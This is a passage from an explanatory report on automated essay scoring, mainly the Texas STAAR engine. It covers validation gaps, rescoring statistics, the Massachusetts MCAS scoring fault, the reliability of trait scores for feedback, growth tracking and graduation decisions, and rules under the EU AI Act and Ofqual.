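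The missing essays appear to be those on which raters disagreed widely. In grade 4, two raters gave the same score for ideas on 61% of held-out essays and 60% of the random sample, but their QWK was 0.82 on the held-out essays and only 0.73 on the random sample. Essays on which raters differed by more than a point had to wait for an expert, so many probably had no final score when retraining began. If so, the engine had fewer essays that divide human readers to learn from, and the held-out test had fewer that could reveal its mistakes.

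Slow human scoring affected some tests more than others. Only 2,515 English II essays were available for retraining, compared with more than 8,000 in grade 4, and the held-out set for English II had 376 essays. Pupils must pass English II to graduate, so it is one of the tests where limited evidence matters most. The agency listed faster human scoring as something to improve.

Another weakness is that Cambium evaluated its own engine. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 8* requires that the tests that will replace STAAR in grades 3 to 8 be found valid and reliable, based on empirical evidence, before pupils take them. Either the state's advisory committees or a body independent of both the agency and the developer must make that finding.

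No comparable figures are public for later tests. The Texas Education Agency's *Technical Digest* page lists 2025 reports on other parts of the testing programme, but its latest report on the engine is for spring 2024. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that it regularly compares engine and human scores during scoring, and that if they diverge too far it pauses scoring, retrains the engine and rescores the affected responses. David DeMatthews, who studies education policy at the University of Texas, told the newspaper that he worries most about monitoring over time because "People stop checking." Publishing the trait-level figures every year would be the simplest way to address that concern.

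### Results for groups of pupils

Agreement in the random sample hardly varied between groups. The table gives averages over the eight essay questions.

| Group | Ideas: QWK | Ideas: exact | Conventions: QWK | Conventions: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 0.88 | 52.0% | 0.83 | 56.3% |
| Boys | 0.89 | 55.7% | 0.84 | 59.5% |
| Black pupils | 0.88 | 56.8% | 0.83 | 59.9% |
| Latino pupils | 0.88 | 55.0% | 0.83 | 58.5% |
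| White pupils | 0.87 | 50.8% | 0.82 | 55.4% |
| Economically disadvantaged pupils | 0.88 | 56.2% | 0.83 | 59.5% |
| Pupils learning English | 0.87 | 57.3% | 0.82 | 60.0% |

The higher exact agreement for pupils learning English may reflect a larger share of essays that deserve zero, which are easy to match, rather than better scoring by the engine.

Averages over eight questions can also hide a difference on one of them. In grade 3, the engine's conventions scores were too low by 0.15 of a standard deviation for White pupils, right at the limit, and by 0.08 for Latino pupils and pupils learning English. In English I, the gap was 0.13 for White pupils and 0.04 for pupils learning English. This is probably because the engine gave too few top marks. Raters gave the highest conventions score to 16% of third-graders' essays and the engine gave it to 9%, which lowers average scores most in groups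 with many strong writers.

### The dispute over zeros

In December 2023, when Texas first used its automated scoring engine, far more pupils than before got zero for their essays, which led to a dispute. Agency officials pointed out that many of the December pupils were retaking the test after failing. In conference slides, the Texas Education Agency (2024) added that the 2023 redesign had changed the essays and their rubrics, which affected scores before machine scoring began.

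In March 2024 the agency let district staff make appointments to view essays that had received zero, but not to question a score or request rescoring. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, a guide from a regional support centre for schools, defends the zeros on the grounds that pupils had written off topic or had not answered the question. Viewing an essay might persuade a teacher that its zero was fair, but measuring how many zeros were unfair would require raters to score a random selection of the essays without knowing the engine's scores.

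The spring 2024 sample provides such a comparison. On all eight questions, raters gave zero for ideas more often than the engine did. In grade 5, raters gave it to 47% of essays and the engine to 38%, and in English II the figures were 23% and 21%. So the engine did not give unusually many zeros to the essays it scored that spring. The comparison leaves out zeros given by rule, which are the most likely to be wrong without anyone noticing. It also does not cover the December 2023 test. The agency's technical report mentions a separate report on that test, but the *Technical Digest* page does not list one.

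### What rescoring requests show

A district or parent who doubts a score can ask for a person to rescore the answer. Menchaca reports that requests to rescore written answers in the spring reading tests rose from 2,758 in 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 scores, about 21% of those submitted. Computers had originally scored 58% of those answers, and people had scored the rest.

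The 21% covers only answers that schools chose to submit, and they had every reason to pick those whose scores looked too low, so it is not the engine's error rate. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a reprint of Menchaca's article, gives the agency's figure that fewer than 0.5% of all written answers changed. That is not an error rate either, because nobody rescored the answers that schools did not submit.

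The rescoring rules also guarantee some increases. A score can rise or stay the same but cannot fall, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). In the spring 2024 sample, the engine's ideas score differed from the raters' on about 46% of essays, and the raters' score was higher on roughly half of those. If schools had submitted essays at random, rescoring would have raised the ideas score on nearly a quarter of them. This is not an exact benchmark for the 21%, because the requests also included short answers, on which scorers agree more often. It still shows that a one-point increase is weak evidence of a mistake.

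The 58% should also be compared with the engine's share of all scores. If the engine gave about 72% of final scores in 2026, as in 2024, then scores given by people were raised at nearly twice the rate of the engine's. But the state deliberately sends people the harder answers, and it has not published how many rescoring requests concerned engine scores and how many concerned human ones, so the 58% does not establish whether the engine is reliable.

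The third-grade results are harder to explain by chance. In 2025, Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% received higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases, the increase was at least 4 points on the essay's 10-point scale. Across the state, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted, compared with 28% for all grades. The way schools chose tests to submit could explain some of this, though it is unclear why they would have chosen so much better in grade 3. Wrongly assigned automatic zeros or a poorly trained model for one question would produce increases of 4 points or more. The state could find the cause by checking how each of those essays got its original score.

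A group of districts had by then sued the state, partly over machine scoring. The Fifteenth Court of Appeals ruled against them in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). The Dallas Morning News reports that the rescoring figures did not persuade the court, because a changed score shows that a person and a machine disagreed but not which of them was right. Andrew Ho, a Harvard testing expert who advises Texas and gave evidence for the state, attributed the low scores to a real decline in achievement. The court's reasoning is sound for a single essay but weaker for a pattern such as the third-grade one, because random disagreement between two equally good scorers would not move most scores in the same direction by several points.

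The score changes matter to pupils, whatever caused them. At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 submitted tests received higher scores after rescoring. Seven pupils went from failing English to passing, and some of them no longer had to take a remedial class. The Austin Chronicle reports that 38 schools in Arlington got higher scores after rescoring, and that some schools' ratings rose by a whole letter.

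In 2025 the state charged $50 for each rescoring request and waived the fee if the score rose. At that rate, the roughly 51,000 unsuccessful requests in 2026 would have cost about $2.6 million. The principal of the Dallas school doubted that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, would risk the $50 themselves. An error is therefore more likely to be corrected where a district is willing to pay.

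### Automatic rescoring near a boundary

Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has rescored a pupil's essay without a request whenever the pupil's total for the reading test is within one point of the next performance level. A new law requires this only from the 2027–28 school year (Texas Education Agency, 2026, *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*).

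This uses human time better than waiting for appeals, since one point is most likely to change a result near a boundary, and no parent has to pay. However, it covers only pupils just below a level, so a pupil who passed by one point because the engine scored the essay too high gets no second reading. In New Zealand, by contrast, markers recheck essays near the boundary between passing and failing.

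Rescoring only the pupils just below the pass mark also raises the pass rate. Suppose 1,000 pupils are one point short, and a second scorer, no more accurate than the first, gives 250 of them a higher score. If the rule that scores cannot fall applies here, 250 more pupils pass and none lose a pass. Anyone comparing results from before and after December 2025 should allow for this, because some of the improvement would come from the new rule rather than better writing.

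### A fault that averages would not show

In Massachusetts, a temporary technical failure, rather than the engine's judgement, led to wrong scores for about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the 2025 state tests (MCAS). *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a Boston.com article, quotes the state education department's account. The department has not said what failed.

A teacher at an elementary school in Lowell discovered the fault in mid-July, after noticing that some pupils' scores did not fit their essays. The state had sent districts preliminary results so that they could report problems. A district official reread three of the essays and judged that one score was off by one point, another was off by two, and the third essay, which had received 0 out of 7, deserved 6. The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and rescored the affected essays, and the department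 considered the matter resolved by early August.

The department described the effect as one or two pupils in each of 145 districts. But 1,400 essays across 145 districts average nearly ten per district, so either that description or one of the other figures is wrong.

Massachusetts also has people score 10% of the essays to check the machine. The Lowell official suggested that 10% might not be enough. But if the state chose those essays at random, about 140 of the wrongly scored ones should have been among them, so the sample probably contained evidence of the error. That evidence would have been easy to overlook in an average, because even if every wrongly scored essay had lost 6 points, the state's average score would have fallen by only about 0.01 of a point.

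Two other ways of using the same human scores would have worked better. One is to flag any essay with a very large gap between the machine's score and the person's, such as a 0 and a 6, so that someone investigates at once. The other is to compare scores by hour or by batch. Suppose the fault lasted an hour, in which the machine scored 5,000 essays and got 1,400 wrong. Of the 500 that people also scored, 140 would be wrong, or 28%, compared with 0.2% over the whole test. Either method works only if the human scores come back before the state releases results.

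### Matching the check to the error

A larger human sample would not fix every weakness in these systems, because each kind of error needs a check designed to find it.

| Error | Check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|
| The engine is too severe or lenient on one trait | Average human and machine scores for that trait, from a random sample |
| A rule gives zero to an essay that deserves marks | Human scoring of a random sample of automatic zeros |
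| Software fails for a short time | Alerts for very large gaps, and comparisons by hour or batch |
| The engine is unsure of a score | Human scoring of low-confidence essays |
| The engine is confident but wrong | A second reading near every boundary, and appeals |
| Engine and raters share a bias | Edited versions of the same essay, scored by different raters |

Severity has to be checked for each trait because errors on two traits can cancel out in the total. In English I, the engine's average was 0.12 of a point too low for conventions and 0.09 too high for ideas. The average total was therefore only 0.03 too low, so checking only totals would have shown almost no problem.

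Checking the automatic zeros would take very little work. If raters read 300 of them, chosen at random, and found none that deserved a point, the state could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% were wrong. But 1% of some 320,000 automatic zeros would still be 3,200 pupils, so it would be worth reading several thousand, with extra essays from grade 3 and from those the copying rule flagged.

Appeals work best for errors that are obvious to someone who knows the pupil. The Lowell teacher could see that a good essay should not have a zero. A teacher is much less likely to notice that a conventions score of 2 should have been 3, and nobody has a reason to appeal against a score that is too high.

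## Deciding what a trait score may be used for

How much evidence a trait score needs depends on how it will be used and how easily the result can be undone. A conventions score one point too low does little harm on a practice draft, where the pupil can disagree with it and carry on. In a graduation test, the same error may prevent the pupil from getting a certificate.

### Feedback on a draft

A wrong score on a draft usually wastes some revision time. An error that recurs on every draft is more harmful, because a pupil whose content score rises whenever they add words will learn to pad their essays. The most useful evidence comes from the editing tests described earlier, which show whether the organisation score rises when the organisation improves. Close agreement with human scores matters less here than in an exam, since the pupil and the teacher can both check the score against the essay.

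Feedback tends to improve writing, but feedback from computers has helped less than feedback from people. Graham, Hebert and Harris (2015), in *Formative Assessment and Writing*, combined experiments with pupils in grades 1 to 8. Feedback from adults raised writing quality by 0.87 of a standard deviation on average, and feedback from computers by 0.38. The researchers found no meaningful benefit from the 6+1 Trait Writing model, a popular method of teaching writing through traits.

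Coe, Hanita and colleagues (2011) ran a larger trial of that model, reported in *An Investigation of the Impact of the 6+1 Trait Writing Model on Grade 5 Student Writing Achievement*. They randomly assigned 74 Oregon schools to use the model or continue as before. Pupils in the schools that used it wrote slightly better essays, by 0.11 of a standard deviation. Of the six traits measured, only organisation, voice and word choice improved by a statistically significant amount.

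Part of the benefit of machine feedback may come through the teacher. *Automated Essay Evaluation Software in English Language Arts Classrooms* (Wilson and Czik, 2016) compared eighth-grade classes that got feedback from both their teacher and PEG Writing, a descendant of Page's program, with classes that got feedback only from their teacher. Teachers who had the program devoted a larger share of their comments to higher-level skills such as ideas and organisation, but their pupils' final drafts were no better than those in the other classes.

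General language models have also helped a little. In *Using LLMs to Bring Evidence-Based Feedback Into the Classroom* (2024), Meyer, Jansen and colleagues had 459 upper-secondary pupils in Germany revise an English essay, some with comments from GPT-3.5 and some with no feedback. The comments improved the revisions by 0.19 of a standard deviation, but this gain was on a single essay and may not carry over to the next.

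None of these experiments separates the effect of an accurate trait score from the effect of comments, extra practice or better teaching. Researchers could do that by giving every pupil the same kind of comments and adding trait scores for only some of them. The scores might even do harm. Butler (1988), in *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, found that fifth- and sixth-graders who received only comments did better on later tasks than those who also received grades. The tasks weren't essays, but a teacher who uses a machine for feedback could reasonably pass on the comments and leave out the scores.

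### Planning a lesson

A teacher who sees low organisation scores across a class may spend a lesson on paragraphs. Random errors in individual scores largely cancel out over 25 pupils, so the main risk is that the machine consistently scores one trait too low. Llama's grammar scores for English learners were about a point too low, and a teacher who trusted them would have concluded that the whole class needed grammar lessons.

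The teacher needs to know the machine's average error on each trait, for pupils of that age and for a similar writing task. Without that evidence, the teacher can read ten of the essays before planning the lesson. If the scores turn out to be wrong, the class will have had one lesson that most of them did not need. Wrong scores do more harm if the teacher uses them to group pupils for a term, because each pupil's place then depends on their own score rather than on the class average.

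### Reporting a trait profile to parents

Parents usually see the number without the essay, so they cannot judge whether a 2 for organisation is right. A wrong profile may lead a family to pay for tutoring the child does not need, or convince the child that they cannot organise their ideas.

The size of the likely error follows from the spread of the scores and their reliability:

$$\text{SE} = s\sqrt{1-r}$$

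The standard error, $SE = s\sqrt{1-r}$, is the typical distance between a pupil's score and their true level, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $r$ is their reliability. With a standard deviation of 1.0 and a reliability of 0.75, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25}$, or 0.5. A range of about one point either side of the score would contain the true level for 95% of pupils, so a pupil who scores 2 for organisation could plausibly have a true level anywhere from 1 to 3. The gap between two traits, which is what parents notice in a profile, is usually less reliable than either score.

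The value of $r$ has to account for variation between essays by the same pupil, which measures of agreement on a single essay leave out. Parents want to know how well their child writes in general, and pupils do better on some topics and types of writing than on others.

Generalisability studies measure how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between pupils, from the writing tasks and from the raters. Each pupil writes several texts, and several raters score each one. In *Writing Evaluation*, Kim, Schatschneider and colleagues (2017) did this with 211 children in grades 3 and 4. Lasting differences between the children accounted for 54% of the variation in scores for stories and 52% for informational writing. About 30% came from children doing better on some tasks than on others, and very little came from the raters. A machine that removed all rater error would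 therefore have made the score on a single essay only slightly more informative.

For *Effect of Genre on the Generalizability of Writing Scores*, Bouwer, Béguin and colleagues (2015) had each pupil write 12 texts across four genres. They found that only 10% of the variation in scores reflected a pupil's general writing skill. They concluded that judging general skill requires at least three texts in each of the four genres, with two raters for each text. Scores from very similar tasks support a conclusion only about that type of writing.

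If scores on two essays by the same pupils correlate at $r_1$, the number of essays needed for a reliability of $R$ is:

$$n = \frac{R\,(1-r_1)}{r_1\,(1-R)}$$

The table applies this to the three features that Page's program counted in pairs of essays written about a month apart, and to a score with a correlation of 0.50, close to what Kim and colleagues found.

| Measure | Correlation between two essays | Essays for a reliability of 0.80 | Essays for a reliability of 0.90 |
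|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length | 0.63 | 3 | 6 |
| Essay length | 0.55 | 4 | 8 |
| Score with a correlation of 0.50 | 0.50 | 4 | 9 |
| Number of spelling errors | 0.23 | 14 | 31 |

The table shows why some traits need more essays than others, although Page's counts are not trait scores and a good conventions score would cover more than spelling. A school could reasonably give parents a profile at the end of a year, based on six or more essays of different types, with the likely range for each trait. After one essay, it should return the essay with comments rather than a profile.

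### Tracking growth

Progress is measured as the difference between two scores, so it contains the errors of both. If each score has a standard error of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is $0.5 \times \sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. A pupil would have to gain about 1.4 points before a teacher could be 95% confident that the change was more than random error.

Real progress is usually slower. If every pupil in a year group truly improved by 0.3 of a point, about a third would still appear to have got worse. Averaging three essays at the start of the year and three at the end would reduce that share to 23%. With one essay per pupil at each end of the year, the average gain for a class of 25 has a margin of error of about 0.28, so a gain of 0.3 would only just be detectable.

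These figures hold only if the writing tasks are equally difficult and the scorer is equally severe both times. A change of language model can easily make the second condition false, and the drop between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 was more than twice the gain in this example. A pupil may lose extra help because of an apparent gain unless the school can show that the same model version scored both sets of essays, or can correct for the change.

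### Comparing schools

Averaging over many pupils greatly reduces random error. For 100 pupils, the standard error of the average falls from 0.5 to $0.5/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.05. Averaging does not remove a consistent error. If a machine marks 0.3 too low, the average will also be about 0.3 too low, even with 10,000 pupils and a standard error of 0.005.

If the machine's scores are too low or too high by the same average amount at every school, the order of the schools does not change. The comparison fails when the average error differs between schools, for example because pupils at one school write in a dialect that the machine marks down, or type on unfamiliar keyboards. An evaluator can look for such differences by having people score a random sample of essays from each school. If the machine's errors had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, a sample of about 100 essays per school would measure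 its average error there to within 0.14 of a point.

Chance also affects which pupils a school has. If scores are used to judge how well a school usually teaches, this year's 100 pupils are a sample, and the standard error of their average is $1.0/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.10. The difference between two such schools has a margin of error of about 0.28, even with perfectly fair scoring. A league table that ranks schools by organisation scores to one decimal place would change from year to year mostly by chance. A wrong ranking can harm many people at once, since a low rating can affect a school's staff, its budget and the families deciding whether to apply.

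### Deciding promotion or graduation

When a trait score is compared with a pass mark, a small error can change whether a pupil passes or fails. Suppose the pass mark is 3.5 and the standard error is 0.5. A pupil whose true level is 3.7 is only 0.4 standard errors above the pass mark, so if the errors follow a bell curve, they will fail about one time in three. A pupil whose true level is 3.3 will pass about one time in three.

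More essays reduce this risk only if the machine's average is right.

| Essays averaged | Standard error | Chance of failing, fair machine | Chance of failing, machine 0.3 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 34% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 21% | 66% |
| 9 | 0.17 | 12% | 73% |

If the machine scores 0.3 too low, this pupil's expected score is 3.4, just below the pass mark. Averaging over more essays then makes the pupil more likely to fail wrongly, because it reduces the random error that could have raised the score to a pass.

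Retakes have a similar limit. With one essay per attempt, the pupil at 3.7 has a 12% chance of failing twice in a row with a fair machine and a 34% chance with the severe one. Retakes also let more weak writers through. The pupil at 3.3 has a 57% chance of passing at least one of two attempts scored by the fair machine. That may be acceptable, since wrongly refusing a certificate usually does more harm than wrongly awarding one, but a school system should be aware that it is making this trade-off.

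A useful figure for the whole test is the share of pupils who would get the same result from a second essay. When scores follow a bell curve and the pass mark is at the average, this is:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

With a reliability of 0.75 and a pass mark at the average, 23% of pupils would get a different pass or fail result on a second, equivalent assessment. With a reliability of 0.90, 14% would. The share is smaller when the pass mark is far from the average, because fewer pupils score near it.

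Promotion or graduation should not depend on a single trait score from one essay. A total across several traits and tasks could contribute to the decision if the testing programme shows that the scoring is neither too harsh nor too lenient near the pass mark, has people reread essays just above and below that mark, and considers the pupil's other work.

### When a teacher has the final say

Schools often respond to worries about machine scores by letting teachers overrule them. This protects pupils only if the teacher's judgement is independent. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), by members of an American group of measurement specialists, describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output even when it is wrong, as a significant challenge for the field.

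The best measurements of people's tendency to defer to computer advice come from outside schools. In *Automation Bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed experiments on decision-support software, mostly in health care. They found that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with having no advice. Teachers may be more or less deferential than doctors, and there is little direct evidence on how they treat machine essay scores.

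A school can test how much the machine's scores influence its teachers. It gives two groups of teachers the same 100 essays and shows one group the machine's scores, after secretly raising or lowering 20 of them by two points. If that group's scores on the 20 essays are on average 0.8 of a point further in the direction of the change than the other group's, the teachers have followed 40% of the error. An ordinary check of agreement would not reveal this problem, since teachers who copy the machine agree with it perfectly. The simplest protection is to have teachers score each essay before they see the machine's score. In Texas, raters do not see it at all.

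### Professional standards

In the United States, the main professional reference is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), from the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. American courts and education departments often refer to the standards, although the standards are not law.

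Several of them apply directly to trait scores. A testing programme should report the reliability of every subscore that people will interpret and, if it encourages people to compare scores, the reliability of the differences between them. If there is a pass mark, the programme should report the standard error near that mark and estimate how many test-takers would get the same result if tested again. A programme that uses automated scoring should document the basis for its method and what responses at each score level look like.

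Schools should consider other relevant information besides a single test score when making decisions that have a major effect on a pupil. Pupils who must pass a test to be promoted or graduate should have a reasonable number of chances to pass it. A vendor that publishes only an average QWK meets almost none of these standards.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. The list of such systems, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, includes those used to evaluate what people have learned, even if the results only "steer the learning process", and those used to assess what level of education a person should receive.

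In May 2026 the Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which interpret the list more narrowly. The education chapter of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) separates grading that counts towards a final result from feedback during learning. Applied to trait scores, the draft gives these results:

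| Use of the trait score | Classification under the draft |
|---|---|
| Feedback on a draft that does not affect a grade | Generally not high-risk |
| Showing a teacher how pupils are progressing | Generally not high-risk |
| Reports that a teacher later uses to set grades | High-risk |
| Marks that count towards a final grade | High-risk |
| Deciding whether a pupil moves up a year | High-risk |

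The third row matters most for schools, because a feedback tool can become a grading tool without any change to the software. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page gives the example of a learning assistant whose end-of-unit reports include grades, strengths and weaknesses. The assistant is high-risk if teachers use those reports when deciding end-of-term grades.

The draft's narrow reading is open to dispute, because a program that assigns remedial grammar lessons based on a conventions score does seem to steer the learning process, which is the law's own wording. A school would be safer treating such a program as high-risk until there are final guidelines or court rulings.

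Having a teacher approve the scores does not change the classification, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the draft. Some limited roles are exempt, such as a tool that checks grades teachers have already given for inconsistencies and leaves any correction to a person. A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasons before selling the system, and no exemption applies to a system that profiles individuals.

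The duties for high-risk systems include managing risks, testing accuracy, keeping records and providing for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits and guard against automation bias. These duties are not yet in force. The EU postponed them in an amending law signed in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now says they start on 2 December 2027 for AI systems used in education.

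Under the amending law, published on EUR-Lex, a system already in use by that date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. An engine retrained on new essays every year could come under the rules earlier if retraining counts as a significant design change.

Technical standards are also late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the supporting standards for high-risk systems has been published, and it covers how providers manage quality. Vendors therefore cannot yet cite an official European standard for the accuracy of their scores.

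### England's rule against machines as sole markers

England's exams regulator, Ofqual, has a stricter rule for qualifications. In September 2023, it told awarding organisations, the bodies that set and mark exams, that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its regulations. One legal reason is that only a person can be an assessor under Ofqual's definition, according to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. Gateway, an awarding organisation, also applies the rule to work that schools and colleges mark themselves.

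Ofqual (2024) gave further reasons in a policy paper, namely that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make marking unfair. Its precautionary approach allows AI to support human marking and check its quality, but calls for more evidence before AI could mark alone. The paper does not count marking software as AI if experts set all of its rules and it cannot adapt beyond them, but this exception does not cover an engine that learns how to score from thousands of essays.

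Ofqual updated the paper on 16 July 2026, and its notice lists fairness and validity among the aims that still guide its work. BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, reports in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* that the regulatory approach "remains the same".

An English awarding organisation could not copy the Texas or New Zealand system under this rule, because in both systems many essays get only the engine's score. The rule does not stop a teacher in England from using a machine for feedback on a practice essay.

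Appeals are another obstacle. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that students should be able to ask why they got a particular mark, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). Students can currently request a second human review, and he warned that this system would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker.

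### Documents to demand

Anyone buying a scorer, or relying on a state's scores, should ask the vendor or agency for these documents before the scores count for anything:

- **The rubric and the rating record.** These should show who scored the training essays, how many people read each one, and how far they agreed on each trait before any discussion.
- **A full table of human and machine scores for each trait.** The essays should come from similar pupils and writing tasks, and should include those on which the raters disagreed.
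- **A reliability study with several essays per pupil.** It should give the standard error for each trait and, if there is a pass mark, the share of pupils who would get the same result again.
- **Evidence that the traits are distinct.** This means the reliability of the gaps between traits, and the correlations between them in both human and machine scores.
- **Results of editing tests.** They should show how each trait score changes when someone alters only the length, spelling, order or evidence.
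- **Results for groups of pupils at equal levels of skill.** Each figure needs a margin of error and the number of pupils behind it.
- **A version history.** It should list every retraining or change of model, with the scores that the old and new versions gave to the same essays.
- **The operating rules.** These cover automatic zeros, which essays a person reads, whether that person sees the machine's score, and how a pupil can appeal and at what cost.
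- **An evaluation by someone independent of the vendor.** In the EU, the buyer should also ask for the provider's written reasons if it claims that the system is not high-risk.
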